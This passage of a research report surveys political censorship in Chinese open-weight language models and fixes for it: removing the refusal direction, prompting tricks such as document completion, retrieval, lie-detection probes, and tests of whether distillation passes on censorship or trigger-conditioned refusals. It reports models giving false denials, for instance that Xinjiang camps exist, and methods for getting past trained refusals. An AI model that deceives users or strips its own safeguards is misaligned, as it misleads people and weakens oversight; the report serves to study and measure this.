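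García-Ferrero and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining refusal more broadly, so their vector comes from official-line answers as well as open refusals. But Yang and colleagues found that judge models miss a lot of reframing. If GPT-OSS-20B is no better at catching it than the judges they tested, some of the 76% of questions that the steered Qwen was counted as answering still got the official line.

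They also say they didn't measure whether the answers were factually correct. Steering can bring out what a model learned in pretraining but can't add anything to it. A model trained only on the government's account of an event will give that account, and one trained on very little about the event may make something up where it used to refuse. García-Ferrero and colleagues are optimistic about this, because Qwen3 turned out to have learned a good deal about the subjects it refused to discuss, including several points of view. That may hold for famous events such as Tiananmen but not for a local protest if censors deleted posts about it from the Chinese web within hours.

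Multiverse Computing's publicity makes stronger claims than its research supports. In *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored*, its description of a modified model it released, the company promises "balanced, objective answers" on sensitive Chinese topics and "effectively unchanged" benchmark results. Its paper gives examples of balanced answers but doesn't measure how common they are, and the best version in the paper lost nine points in engineering. The released model may use different settings, so a buyer would need results for that exact version.

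There is very little evidence on whether weight edits improve factual answers. One hobbyist combined fine-tuning with a weight edit and scored the model on whether it stated the expected facts about censored subjects, which the larger studies didn't measure. According to the model card, *BigBubba Qwen3.6 27B*, adding the edit changed the score from 18.00 to 17.80, so it didn't help. This was a single informal test on a model that fine-tuning had already changed.

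Interpretic AI similarly warns that an answer from its own model isn't necessarily correct just because it has real content. The drop from 98 censored answers to 4 therefore doesn't show how many of the other 109 are true. Someone could find out using Pan and Xu's questions, because their study also checked answers for key facts.

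## What can be done while the model is running?

A company that uses a Chinese model through an API can write a system prompt, add worked examples or documents, send some questions to another model, and check answers before displaying them, though it can't retrain the model or change its activations. In tests, the best prompts made several Chinese models far more accurate on censored subjects, but no method eliminated all the false answers.

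Prompts can't help when a filter outside the model blocks the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) shows DeepSeek's own API returning the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of a reply. An application builder who gets this error has to send the question to another host or another model.

### What the models know but leave out

A better prompt can only bring out facts that the model has already learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Chinese models know by questioning two Qwen3 models about 12 censored subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and the Hong Kong protests.

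GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each subject, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. A refusal scored 50 out of 100 here and a false answer scored close to 0, so questions that Qwen got wrong were more likely to be kept than ones it declined. One of the test questions is what led to Liu Xiaobo's detention in late 2008. A good answer mentions Charter 08, the democratic manifesto Liu helped to write.

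The researchers drew the correct facts from 20 answers to each question by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged it correct. This produced more than 1,500 facts. Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times. Gemini recorded which facts each reply mentioned or contradicted, and scored the reply's honesty from 0 to 100 based on accuracy and completeness.

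A single reply from Qwen3-32B contained 44.9% of the facts on average. For 68.8% of the facts, ten replies stated the fact correctly more often than they contradicted it. The model could therefore produce many facts that a single reply left out or got wrong.

The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave only 26.5% of the facts over ten replies, but 73.2% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects, so the fine-tuning can't have taught it the facts.

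### System prompts, worked examples and other methods

Casademunt and colleagues used these two models to compare several ways of getting more honest answers. Three of them work entirely through the text given to the model:

- The system prompt tells the model to be honest. The best wording for Qwen3-32B included "Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information". Qwen3-VL-8B did best when told that it was "a neutral encyclopedia".
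- Worked examples, also called few-shot prompting, put 16 earlier questions and truthful answers before the user's question. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The model being tested had written the answers itself.
- Document completion drops the chat format and gives the model an unfinished document. The document describes a "censored Chinese AI" that evades the user's question, explains that a more objective system would answer differently, and ends with the label "Unbiased AI:". The model then writes what comes next.

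In this test, prefilling starts the reply with a restatement of the question. The other methods change the model itself by removing the refusal direction from its weights, steering its activations towards honesty, or fine-tuning it on honest replies. In the table, "false" means that a reply contradicted at least one reference fact.

| Method | Qwen3-32B honesty score | Qwen3-32B false | Qwen3-VL-8B honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B false |
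|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| System prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Worked examples | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Document completion | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Prefilled reply | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| Refusal direction removed | 55.2 | 23.4% | 26.1 | 57.8% |
| Honesty steering | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
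| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Changing the system prompt is the easiest measure, but it did little. Qwen3-32B mentioned more facts but gave false answers about as often as before. Qwen3-VL-8B gave fewer false answers, but mainly because its refusal rate rose from 17.6% to 35.4%. Adding an instruction such as "be honest and unbiased" may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

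Worked examples with truthful answers did much better on Qwen3-32B, but their truthfulness doesn't seem to be the whole reason, since honesty also rose noticeably when the researchers filled the prompt with random chat instead. Post-training may have taught the model to be guarded mostly when a sensitive question opens the conversation. If so, a test that asks each question in a fresh chat will overstate the slant in long conversations. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and was smaller with 32.

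Removing the refusal direction cut Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals to 0.6%, but the share of replies with a false statement rose by 12 percentage points.

#### Fine-tuning on general honesty

Unlike the fine-tunes from Perplexity and Microsoft, honesty fine-tuning doesn't require training on political answers. In the best training set, a system prompt sometimes tells the assistant to deceive the user. The assistant replies, the user asks whether that reply was "fully honest and unbiased", and the assistant gives a truthful assessment. One pass through about 5,000 such examples was enough for the first comparisons, and most runs needed only one graphics processor.

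This was the best method for Qwen3-VL-8B and one of the weaker ones for Qwen3-32B. Ordinary instruction-following examples from the public Alpaca dataset also made the models more truthful, but not when DeepSeek had rewritten the answers. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have partly undone the censorship training or moved the models towards non-Chinese values. Honesty examples written by Qwen itself generally worked better than those written by Anthropic's Claude, which is encouraging for a provider worried about importing someone else's views.

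### Do the prompts work on bigger models?

Casademunt and colleagues repeated the two best prompting methods on three much larger models. The table gives the results for worked examples.

| Model | Honesty score | False | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 → 76.9 | 37.6% → 13.1% | 16.1% → 7.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 → 74.6 | 43.9% → 17.7% | 19.6% → 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 → 50.5 | 43.8% → 31.0% | 19.0% → 8.2% |

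DeepSeek's reasoning often referred to the wide range of factual questions the user had already asked, and this seemed to make the model more likely to answer the sensitive one. The effect on Qwen3.5 was much smaller, and almost a third of its replies still contradicted a known fact.

Document completion worked better on Qwen3.5, raising its honesty score to 75.6 and cutting false replies to 13.8%. DeepSeek's false replies fell to 5.6%, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9%. MiniMax's ten replies together gave 91.7% of the facts, compared with 41.3% for its ordinary replies.

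But document completion is awkward to build into a product. It needs a host that accepts plain text as well as chat messages. The model also tends to keep writing after it has answered, often inventing more questions with a censored and an uncensored reply to each, so the application has to cut the text off in the right place. Labelling the Chinese answer as censored in the prompt could also push the model towards the opposite position on matters such as Taiwan's status.

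The honesty score wouldn't reliably catch that. The researchers chose facts that Chinese models would probably censor, so a reply can score well by stating them without giving Beijing's view. The questions are also in English, and Chinese prompts tend to produce more slanted answers. Because the test consists of questions that Qwen3-32B answered especially badly, the percentages don't show how often these models mislead people in everyday use.

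Worked examples are easier to deploy, but they make every request longer. If each of the 16 question-and-answer pairs takes 200 tokens, the model has to read another 3,200 tokens per request. A builder could avoid most of this extra reading by adding the examples only when a question concerns China.

### Telling the model where it works

Another simple change is to tell the model who is using it. Ozerov suspected that models treat the language of a question as a clue to the answer people expect. To test this, Vals AI used a system prompt to tell the model that it was deployed inside a company. Different versions of the prompt placed the company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan, or gave no location.

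Naming the United States in the system prompt generally reduced the pro-China lean. Some models answered more favourably about China when the prompt said the company was in mainland China than when it said the company was American. A developer in Chicago could therefore get somewhat less slanted answers by adding a sentence to the system prompt that truthfully says the company is American.

Those answers may not be more accurate. If the model adjusts its answers to the views expected of an American employer, it may replace one slant with another, and Vals AI's scale doesn't clearly distinguish balanced answers from critical ones. A Chinese subsidiary of the same firm might also get different answers to the same questions. It would be safer to say where the model is deployed and ask it to attribute disputed claims, then compare the results with those from a prompt that names no country.

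Vals AI also ran Chinese models inside two coding-agent programs, Pi and DeepSeek's own. Agent software lets a model carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a file editor. Refusals, endorsements of official positions and the overall lean typically decreased, according to Ozerov, who hedges that the software "seemingly" reduces the lean.

One possible reason is that agent software puts many instructions and tool descriptions before the question. Casademunt and colleagues' result with random chat suggests that unrelated text can loosen a model's restrictions. The setting may also lead the model to respond as it would to a programmer rather than a member of the Chinese public. This effect alone doesn't justify adopting agent software, but a firm that already uses it should test the model inside it, since results from a plain chat may not apply.

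### Giving the model documents

In retrieval, the application searches the web or a chosen collection for relevant passages, adds them to the prompt and asks the model to answer from them. Unlike the prompts above, retrieval can supply facts the model never learned, such as news from after its training ended. For a question about Qin Gang, the application could supply a news report of his removal and what the foreign ministry said about it.

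There is very little evidence about how well supplying documents works. No published study seems to have compared a Chinese open-weight model's answers to the same political questions with and without good documents. The model might still refuse, or repeat only the parts of the documents that suit the official line. A provider could test this fairly easily by attaching a passage with the key facts to each of Pan and Xu's 145 questions and counting how many of those facts appear in the answers.

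Retrieval can also introduce bias that the model didn't have. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about territorial disputes. When they supplied documents from a country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims. State media in English, aimed at foreign readers, had the strongest effect, so searching only in English doesn't avoid the problem. Their dataset includes 2.35 million English pages from Chinese state outlets.

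Searching in Chinese has a separate risk. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) studied which news sites AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok cite, and found that they favored a country's state-controlled media when asked in that country's language. If searches run for Chinese models show the same pattern, a Chinese-speaking user could get both a slanted source and a model already biased in the same direction.

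#### Why a blocklist isn't enough

Excluding state media sites from the search would probably still let through Chinese state wording from other sites. *SWARM* (2026) tested a similar blocklist on search results that might support Russian propaganda. The blocklist missed 251 documents that did support it, and 69% of these came from ordinary news organisations, governments, international bodies or fact-checkers. Waight and colleagues found in training data that Chinese state wording also spreads well beyond official sites.

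Blocking every outlet classed as state-controlled could also remove useful reporting. The database that Li and colleagues use puts Al Jazeera and Radio Free Asia in that category, along with Xinhua, China's official news agency. The American government funds Radio Free Asia, which has long reported on Xinjiang in Uyghur.

Having a language model read each document works better than judging it by its web address, but the model still makes mistakes. In *SWARM*, the best model scored 0.71 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly flagged documents. Many of the wrongly flagged documents discussed a propaganda claim factually without endorsing it.

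For a product that often deals with Chinese politics, a hand-picked collection of sources is probably better than an open web search. It should include official statements, but each passage should be labeled with its publisher so that the model can attribute the claim. The application can also translate the question and search in more than one language. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has shown how much they reduce slant in a Chinese model.

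### Checking answers before users see them

If the model still gives false answers despite prompts and documents, the application can check each answer before displaying it. The model that wrote the answer can do the checking, so no second model is needed. Even a censored model did this fairly well when Casademunt and colleagues presented its answer as another model's work and asked whether it was correct. They also tried asking the model, after its reply, whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased.

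Another option is a linear probe, a small program that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags the answer if the total is high enough. The researchers trained theirs on 306 pairs of identical statements. In each pair, the user had asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. One pair was about blue whales, for example, and none concerned Chinese politics.

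| Checker | Qwen3-32B: false answers caught | Qwen3-32B: truthful answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers caught | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same model, answer presented as another's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same model, asked to confess | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Linear probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

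The wording of the request matters a lot. Qwen3-VL-8B caught nearly all the false answers when the prompt attributed them to another model, but when asked to confess, it admitted fault more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The linear probe's errors went in opposite directions on the two models, so a provider would have to set the probe's threshold separately for each.

#### Larger probes

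In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more powerful probes on FIBS, a much bigger dataset of 163,016 conversations. In half of them, a statement contradicts something established earlier, for example when an assistant misreports a tool's result. The most flexible probe is a small neural network that compares activations across many tokens and several of the model's layers.

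The researchers then ran the probes, without further training, on answers to the 90 questions from Casademunt and colleagues. After each answer they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes", and read the activations. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag about 5% of honest answers in data from FIBS.

The most flexible probe caught at least 86% of the false answers from Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion to 397 billion parameters, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the truthful ones. On Kimi K3, it caught all the false answers and flagged none of the truthful ones, while the simplest probe caught only 17% of the false answers. The most flexible probe wrongly flagged most truthful answers from the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 2 billion parameters.

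These results come from the easy cases. A judge model scored each answer for falsehood from 0 to 100, and the researchers used only answers below 10 or above 90, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers also came from few questions, only two for one model. Casademunt and colleagues dropped ambiguous answers too, using a less strict rule. When Yang and colleagues tested a judge model on ordinary replies, it detected only 44% of those that people had labeled as reframed, which may be closer to what a live service would achieve.

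A probe like this also detects only statements that the model treats as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude statements that are misleading but true. An answer about Xinjiang that describes new roads and rising incomes but never mentions the camps could therefore pass, and so could a false claim that the model learned from state media and treats as true. To catch these answers, the checker needs either an independent source of facts or a separate test for balance.

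Probes take little compute, but they need the model's activations. Hosts and builders who run the model on their own machines have these. Someone who rents access can usually only send the answer back to the same model, or to another one, to judge.

### Most warnings may be false alarms

Even an accurate check can raise more false alarms than true ones, because most questions have nothing to do with Chinese politics. Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions and 200 of the answers are slanted. A check that catches 90% of the slanted answers flags 180. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,800, it raises 490 false alarms. Only 180 of the 670 flagged answers, or 27%, are slanted.

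At Qwen3-VL-8B's rates for judging its own answers, the check would catch 191 slanted answers and raise 2,842 false alarms. Those rates come from political questions. The model may do better on non-political requests, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets, but a provider would have to measure that.

Checking fewer answers reduces false alarms. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 questions concern Chinese politics, and all 200 slanted answers are responses to those questions. If the service checks only those 500 answers, a 5% false-alarm rate on the 300 good ones produces 15 false alarms instead of 490. About 92% of the flagged answers are then slanted. The service has to recognise which questions concern Chinese politics, and it will miss some that do so only indirectly.

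### Label, regenerate or reroute?

When the check flags an answer, the service can display it with a warning, have the model write a new one, or send the question to a different model. The next table compares these options for the example in which the service checks all 10,000 answers, assuming ten seconds to write an answer and one second to check it. The rates of false replies among new answers come from Casademunt and colleagues' test, and are 20.7% for Qwen3-32B with worked examples and 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

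| Response to a flag | Extra answers written | Wait for a flagged answer | Slanted answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 11 seconds | 200, of which 180 carry a warning |
| Regenerate with worked examples | 670 | 21 seconds | about 57 |
| Reroute to another model | 670 | 21 seconds | about 27 |

The last two totals include the 20 slanted answers that the check missed. The calculation assumes that the rates from the test apply here and that rewriting a good answer never makes it slanted.

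Labelling takes the fewest resources of any response and lets the user decide what to do with the answer. It suits reframed answers, where the user otherwise can't see that anything is missing. But in this example 490 good answers also get a warning, and people soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

Regenerating an answer keeps the question on the same machine. Asking again with the same prompt may help, since Qwen often gives different answers to the same question, but it won't help with a model that consistently repeats the official line. A different prompt, such as one with worked examples, is therefore a better choice for the second attempt.

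Rerouting leaves the fewest slanted answers in this comparison, but the comparison favors GPT-4.1 mini because the reference facts came from its own replies. The other model may have its own political biases and may cost more. Rerouting may also send the question to another company, which wouldn't suit a bank that chose an open-weight model to keep its data in-house. If the bank has the hardware, it could run a second, non-Chinese open-weight model instead.

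All three responses make users wait, even when the answer turns out to be fine. Chat services normally display an answer as the model writes it, but a service that checks the complete answer has to hold it back for 11 seconds. If the service displays the text and removes it afterwards, users will already have read some of it.

A service can avoid the wait by choosing the model before generating an answer. Suppose the other model costs five times as much per answer. Sending it all 500 questions about Chinese politics would raise the cost of generating the 10,000 answers by about 20%. Checking the original model's answers to those 500 questions first, and rerouting only the 195 that the check flags, would raise it by about 10%, plus the cost of the checks. The direct route costs more, but it lets the service display answers immediately and doesn't rely on a check that could miss slanted ones.

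## Do models built from Chinese models inherit the slant?

Companies also build their own models from Chinese ones, which could spread the slant to products that don't have a Chinese name. The risk depends mostly on whether a company starts from the Chinese model's weights or only trains on its answers. A fine-tuned copy starts out with all of the original's political behaviour. A model of another origin trained only on a Chinese model's answers seems to pick up little of the slant if those answers aren't about politics, but a few dozen political answers in the training data may be enough to pass it on.

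### Copying the weights or the answers

In March 2026 the coding company Cursor drew criticism for building its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). Composer 2 started from Kimi's weights, so it also started with whatever Moonshot had taught Kimi about Taiwan or Tiananmen. There is no particular reason to expect further training on code to remove that behaviour. It can change by accident, as when ordinary instruction-following examples made Qwen more truthful in Casademunt and colleagues' tests, but a developer can't count on this.

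In distillation, a developer puts questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. This doesn't copy the teacher's weights, so the student can be an entirely different model from another company. Developers do this because a small student can learn a narrow task from a large teacher and then do it much more cheaply.

The student model can learn the slant from replies that contain it. If DeepSeek gives the Chinese government's line on Taiwan and the developer leaves that answer in the training data, the student learns to imitate it. A trait can also pass through unrelated text, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher with some trait, such as a preference for owls, wrote sequences of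 numbers. Students trained on the numbers picked up the trait even after filtering, but only if they shared a base model with the teacher.

A toy model with a single weight shows why the starting point might matter. The weight starts at 1, the model writes numbers equal to twice the weight, and its favourability towards Beijing is three times the weight. Political training raises the teacher's weight to 1.5, so its numbers go from 2 to 3. A student that starts from the same model can only learn to write 3 by raising its own weight to 1.5, which also raises its favourability from 3 to 4.5, even though the numbers don't mention politics. In a model with a different starting point, separate weights might control the two outputs, so the student could learn the numbers without its favourability changing. Real models have billions of weights, and those that control the two outputs overlap only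 partly.

### A finance model taught by DeepSeek

In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested whether a model trained on a Chinese model's outputs about an unrelated subject also picks up its censorship. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (writing as cgorlla), describes the experiment in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning, such as pricing options, to its main student model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

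CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts to separate Chinese censorship from general caution. One prompt in each pair asked about a Chinese subject and the other about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor (the Soviet famine in Ukraine). Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (0.948). CTGT measured slant as the gap between the two scores in each pair. A model that is evasive about every famine would get similar scores on both prompts and a gap close to zero.

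DeepSeek's gap on the main political pairs was 45.45 points, about seven standard deviations above chance. Every student stayed within one point of the model it started from. When CTGT asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence they existed, while the student described "internment-type facilities".

This is good evidence about one kind of project, in which a model is trained on narrow data that contains nothing politically sensitive about China. Several readers of Gorlla's post objected that such data made the result obvious. Gorlla replied that CTGT had expected the result but wanted data, because companies and officials were debating the risk without any. He also thinks most companies use distillation for this kind of narrow training.

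However, the experiment was small. A critic in the discussion quotes CTGT's own write-up as listing 220 training prompts and 181 retained answers, far fewer than a developer would use to build a general assistant. Albergotti adds that the study tested only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship didn't carry over. The teacher and student had different starting weights, so the result doesn't show what would happen if DeepSeek taught a Qwen model. CTGT next plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student.

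Albergotti suggests that the research strengthens the case for American companies to use Chinese open models, "or at least" to distil from them. The research supports only the case for distilling. CTGT's student models did not start from Chinese weights, so the results don't show whether a product like Composer 2, which did, inherits the slant.

### DeepSeek's own distilled models

DeepSeek has done distillation on a far larger scale. It used about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from R1, four based on Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. To test whether these models inherited R1's censorship, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (*R1dacted*, 2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, most of them from Reddit and Twitter. They had dropped questions that any of three American models flagged as harmful, so ordinary safety refusals shouldn't affect the result.

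The six models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of these questions, by refusing or giving a stock pro-China reply. Most of these cases concerned Tiananmen. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored answers had slipped into DeepSeek's training examples.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Cyberey and Evans' tests, in which three of the same models refused at least a quarter of the political prompts and usually skipped their reasoning. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of a public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, because many asked for something harmful. If Cyberey and Evans' collection included many prompts like these, some of the refusals they counted were ordinary safety refusals.

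That doesn't explain the skipped reasoning, which was rare on harmful prompts that had nothing to do with China. The two teams may have run the models with different software settings, since some software automatically fills in the start of the reasoning section. Rager and colleagues' crawler also found Chinese political topics that were refused by the 70-billion-parameter version, which DeepSeek built on Llama. *R1dacted* alone is not enough to conclude that distilled models don't inherit the censorship.

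Naseh and colleagues selected questions that R1 failed on, so their set may also understate the slant in other models. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from the same company, censored only 13.4% of the questions. A student could fail on other questions that R1 answered.

#### How many political answers does it take?

Naseh and colleagues then tried to transfer the censorship on purpose. They added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. They tested the trained model on 200 new questions about Taiwan.

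Ten added answers made the model censor 82% of the new questions, and 30 made it censor 95.5%. When the ten answers were stock refusals instead of R1's usual patriotic replies, it censored 98.5%, perhaps because identical wording is easier to learn.

As the researchers added more Taiwan answers, the model also censored more questions on ten other sensitive subjects. It began to answer some biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first. These changes would have been hard to detect with tests of general ability. A model trained with 30 Taiwan answers scored 81.2% on one maths test, compared with 84.6% for a model trained on the same examples without them, and it scored slightly better on two other tests.

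The student in this experiment was a Chinese model, so the Taiwan answers may have strengthened a tendency it already had from Alibaba's training. An American model might need more of them to show the same effect. Even so, a developer who removes most of the political answers from a training set could easily leave 30 behind.

### Nvidia's Nemotron and Portugal's AMALIA

Two models from outside China may already have inherited the slant by accident. In its September 2026 test, Aleph Alpha found the official Chinese line in 17% of answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha links this to about 3,500 of the 9.3 million records in the model's post-training data, which it traces to DeepSeek and Qwen.

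The 3,500 can't be all the records that Chinese models wrote. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), lists 64,000 instruction-following replies from DeepSeek-V3 and 822,000 tool-use examples written by three Qwen models and GPT-OSS-120B. Aleph Alpha may have counted only the records on politically sensitive subjects, which would fit its explanation.

If so, Nemotron and CTGT's students could differ simply because of their training data. CTGT's data had no political answers to imitate, while Nvidia's may have had thousands. That would be more than a hundred times as many as in the Taiwan experiment, but a much smaller share of the data, about one record in 2,700 compared with about one in 34. The Taiwan experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share matters more.

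The link between those records and Nemotron's answers is still Aleph Alpha's interpretation. Some of the 17% could come from state media text in pretraining, or from the much larger number of non-political records that Chinese models wrote. Retraining the model without the 3,500 records would test the link directly.

AMALIA, a publicly funded language model for European Portuguese, is based on a European model called EuroLLM. In October 2026 the French writer Tristan Mendès France asked both models about the Xinjiang camps, the Uyghurs, Mao and the shootings of June 1989. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that AMALIA answered "no" in 26 of 36 cases, while EuroLLM never did. The denials were most common in Chinese (11 of 12), followed by Portuguese (9 of 12) and English (6 of 12). One reply in Portuguese denied that there were internment camps in Xinjiang.

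Something in AMALIA's additional training therefore seems to have introduced the denials. Mendès France points to its safety data, some of which the developers generated with DeepSeek. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre et al., 2026) describes a set of English examples on "sensitive topics" that the developers made with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The set supplied 0.258% of the fine-tuning text.

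That set is a plausible source, because DeepSeek's safe answers on sensitive topics may well carry its slant on Xinjiang. But other training data could also be responsible. About 57% of the fine-tuning text came from Nvidia's Nemotron post-training datasets, and Chinese models may have written some of that too. In a later stage of training, the developers used Qwen's maths answers as examples of good replies. The test was small and apparently relied on yes-or-no questions, which can give different results from open ones. Matched questions about atrocities in other countries would show whether AMALIA denies atrocities in general.

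#### A slant without a known Chinese teacher

Waight and colleagues found that American models also answer more favourably about China in Chinese. Text from the Chinese web could account for this, so a pro-China answer in Chinese doesn't prove that a model learned from a Chinese one.

Mistral Medium is a more extreme example. According to Mendès France, it denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 replies in Chinese but in none of ten in French and English. Mistral may have trained it on text from Chinese models, or it may have learned the denial from Chinese websites; the replies alone don't show which.

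### Which traits survive distillation?

The training method also affects what a student inherits. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, but the text records only the picks. If the developer has the teacher's weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model, the student can also learn to match the probabilities, which contain more information. For example, a teacher that answers a question normally might still have given "I'm sorry" a 2% chance as the opening, and the student would learn that too.

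Mansurov and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They trained teacher models to refuse questions containing certain trigger words and otherwise behave normally, which is roughly how a model censors particular subjects. Student models then learned from a teacher's replies to 3,000 ordinary questions, none of which taught the refusal directly. The table shows how often each student refused questions containing the trigger that transferred best.

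| Student | Before distillation | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

Students trained only on the teacher's text picked up almost none of its refusals, even though each came from the same model family as its teacher, while students trained on its probabilities picked up many. This trigger consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", which also occur in ordinary questions, so the teacher's probabilities may have shifted slightly on those questions too. With rarer triggers, the students trained on probabilities refused less often. A subject like Taiwan probably falls between the common and rare triggers, since the words "China" and "government" appear in many harmless questions.

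Unlike refusals, knowledge passed from teacher to student. When Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on exam questions, students that learned only from its text about other things did better on the exam. One student's score rose from 26.3% to 31.3%, while the same training from an ordinary teacher had no effect. That gain is about ten questions, and most of the experiments used a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers favour the explanation that broad knowledge slightly changes a teacher's wording almost everywhere, while a conditional refusal changes nothing until the trigger appears.

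By that reasoning, a student model trained on a teacher's finance answers shouldn't pick up the teacher's refusal to discuss Tiananmen, which is consistent with CTGT's result. The student might pick up a general tendency to side with governments, because that tendency could affect the teacher's wording on many subjects.

#### Can a general attitude cross between model families?

Subliminal learning seemed to require a shared base model, which would protect an American model trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Tang and Yen (2026) cast doubt on this in *Imprinting*. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach a goal, and another version to avoid such risks. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both answered correctly. The training text contained no harmful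 requests and no refusals.

Students from other model families still took on the teacher's attitude toward harm. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, but in only 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The gap persisted when another model paraphrased all the training answers. When Tang and Yen then trained students on pairs of better and worse answers to safety questions, the students became more cautious, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those taught by the unmodified Qwen model. Fine-tuning on safety examples instead made all of these students much less cautious.

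Granite hardly changed, however, when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model. The students' refusals of openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, which again suggests that general attitudes pass more easily than specific refusals.

Tang and Yen didn't test politics, and they deliberately gave their teacher models contrasting attitudes. But their training data came from a pool of 16,364 questions, many more than CTGT used. A company that distils a general assistant from millions of DeepSeek replies therefore shouldn't assume that different starting weights will stop its model from inheriting the slant.

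### What to test before release

The most informative comparison includes the teacher, the student before training, and the student afterwards. CTGT has published its prompts, scoring rules and code as LineageEval, so a provider can measure the gap for all three models in the same way. The share of the teacher's extra slant that the student picked up is then

(gap after training − gap before training) / (teacher's gap − gap before training)

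If the teacher's gap is 45 and the student's rose from 5 to 13 during training, the student picked up 8 of a possible 40 points, or 20%. If GPT-OSS started with a gap near zero, CTGT's result of less than one point corresponds to at most about 2%.

This calculation doesn't work for a fine-tuned Chinese model. If Composer 2 had kept all of Kimi's slant, the two would have the same gap and the calculated change would be zero. Composer 2's developer would need to compare both with a non-Chinese model.

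The number of questions limits what a good result can show. EuroLLM's 0 denials in 36 answers are consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%, even if the answers are treated as independent. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a provider needs about 300 answers with no failures in each language, because a combined score can hide failures that occur only in Chinese.

The provider should also check the training data. If the provider records which model wrote each example, it can search the examples written by Chinese models for political subjects, starting with the safety data, where a developer is most likely to have asked for answers on sensitive topics. If the finished model still has a larger gap than the model it was built from, the provider can train a small version without the suspect examples and see whether the gap shrinks.

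## Do the fixes hold outside direct political questions?

Developers have tuned and tested most of these fixes on direct questions about Chinese politics, but most people use the models for other things, such as code, translations and summaries. The bias in these other uses can appear as a changed place name, an answer about Australia that turns into praise of Beijing, or a less secure website. The evidence that the fixes hold is fairly good for questions about other countries, mixed for code, and thin for translation and summaries.

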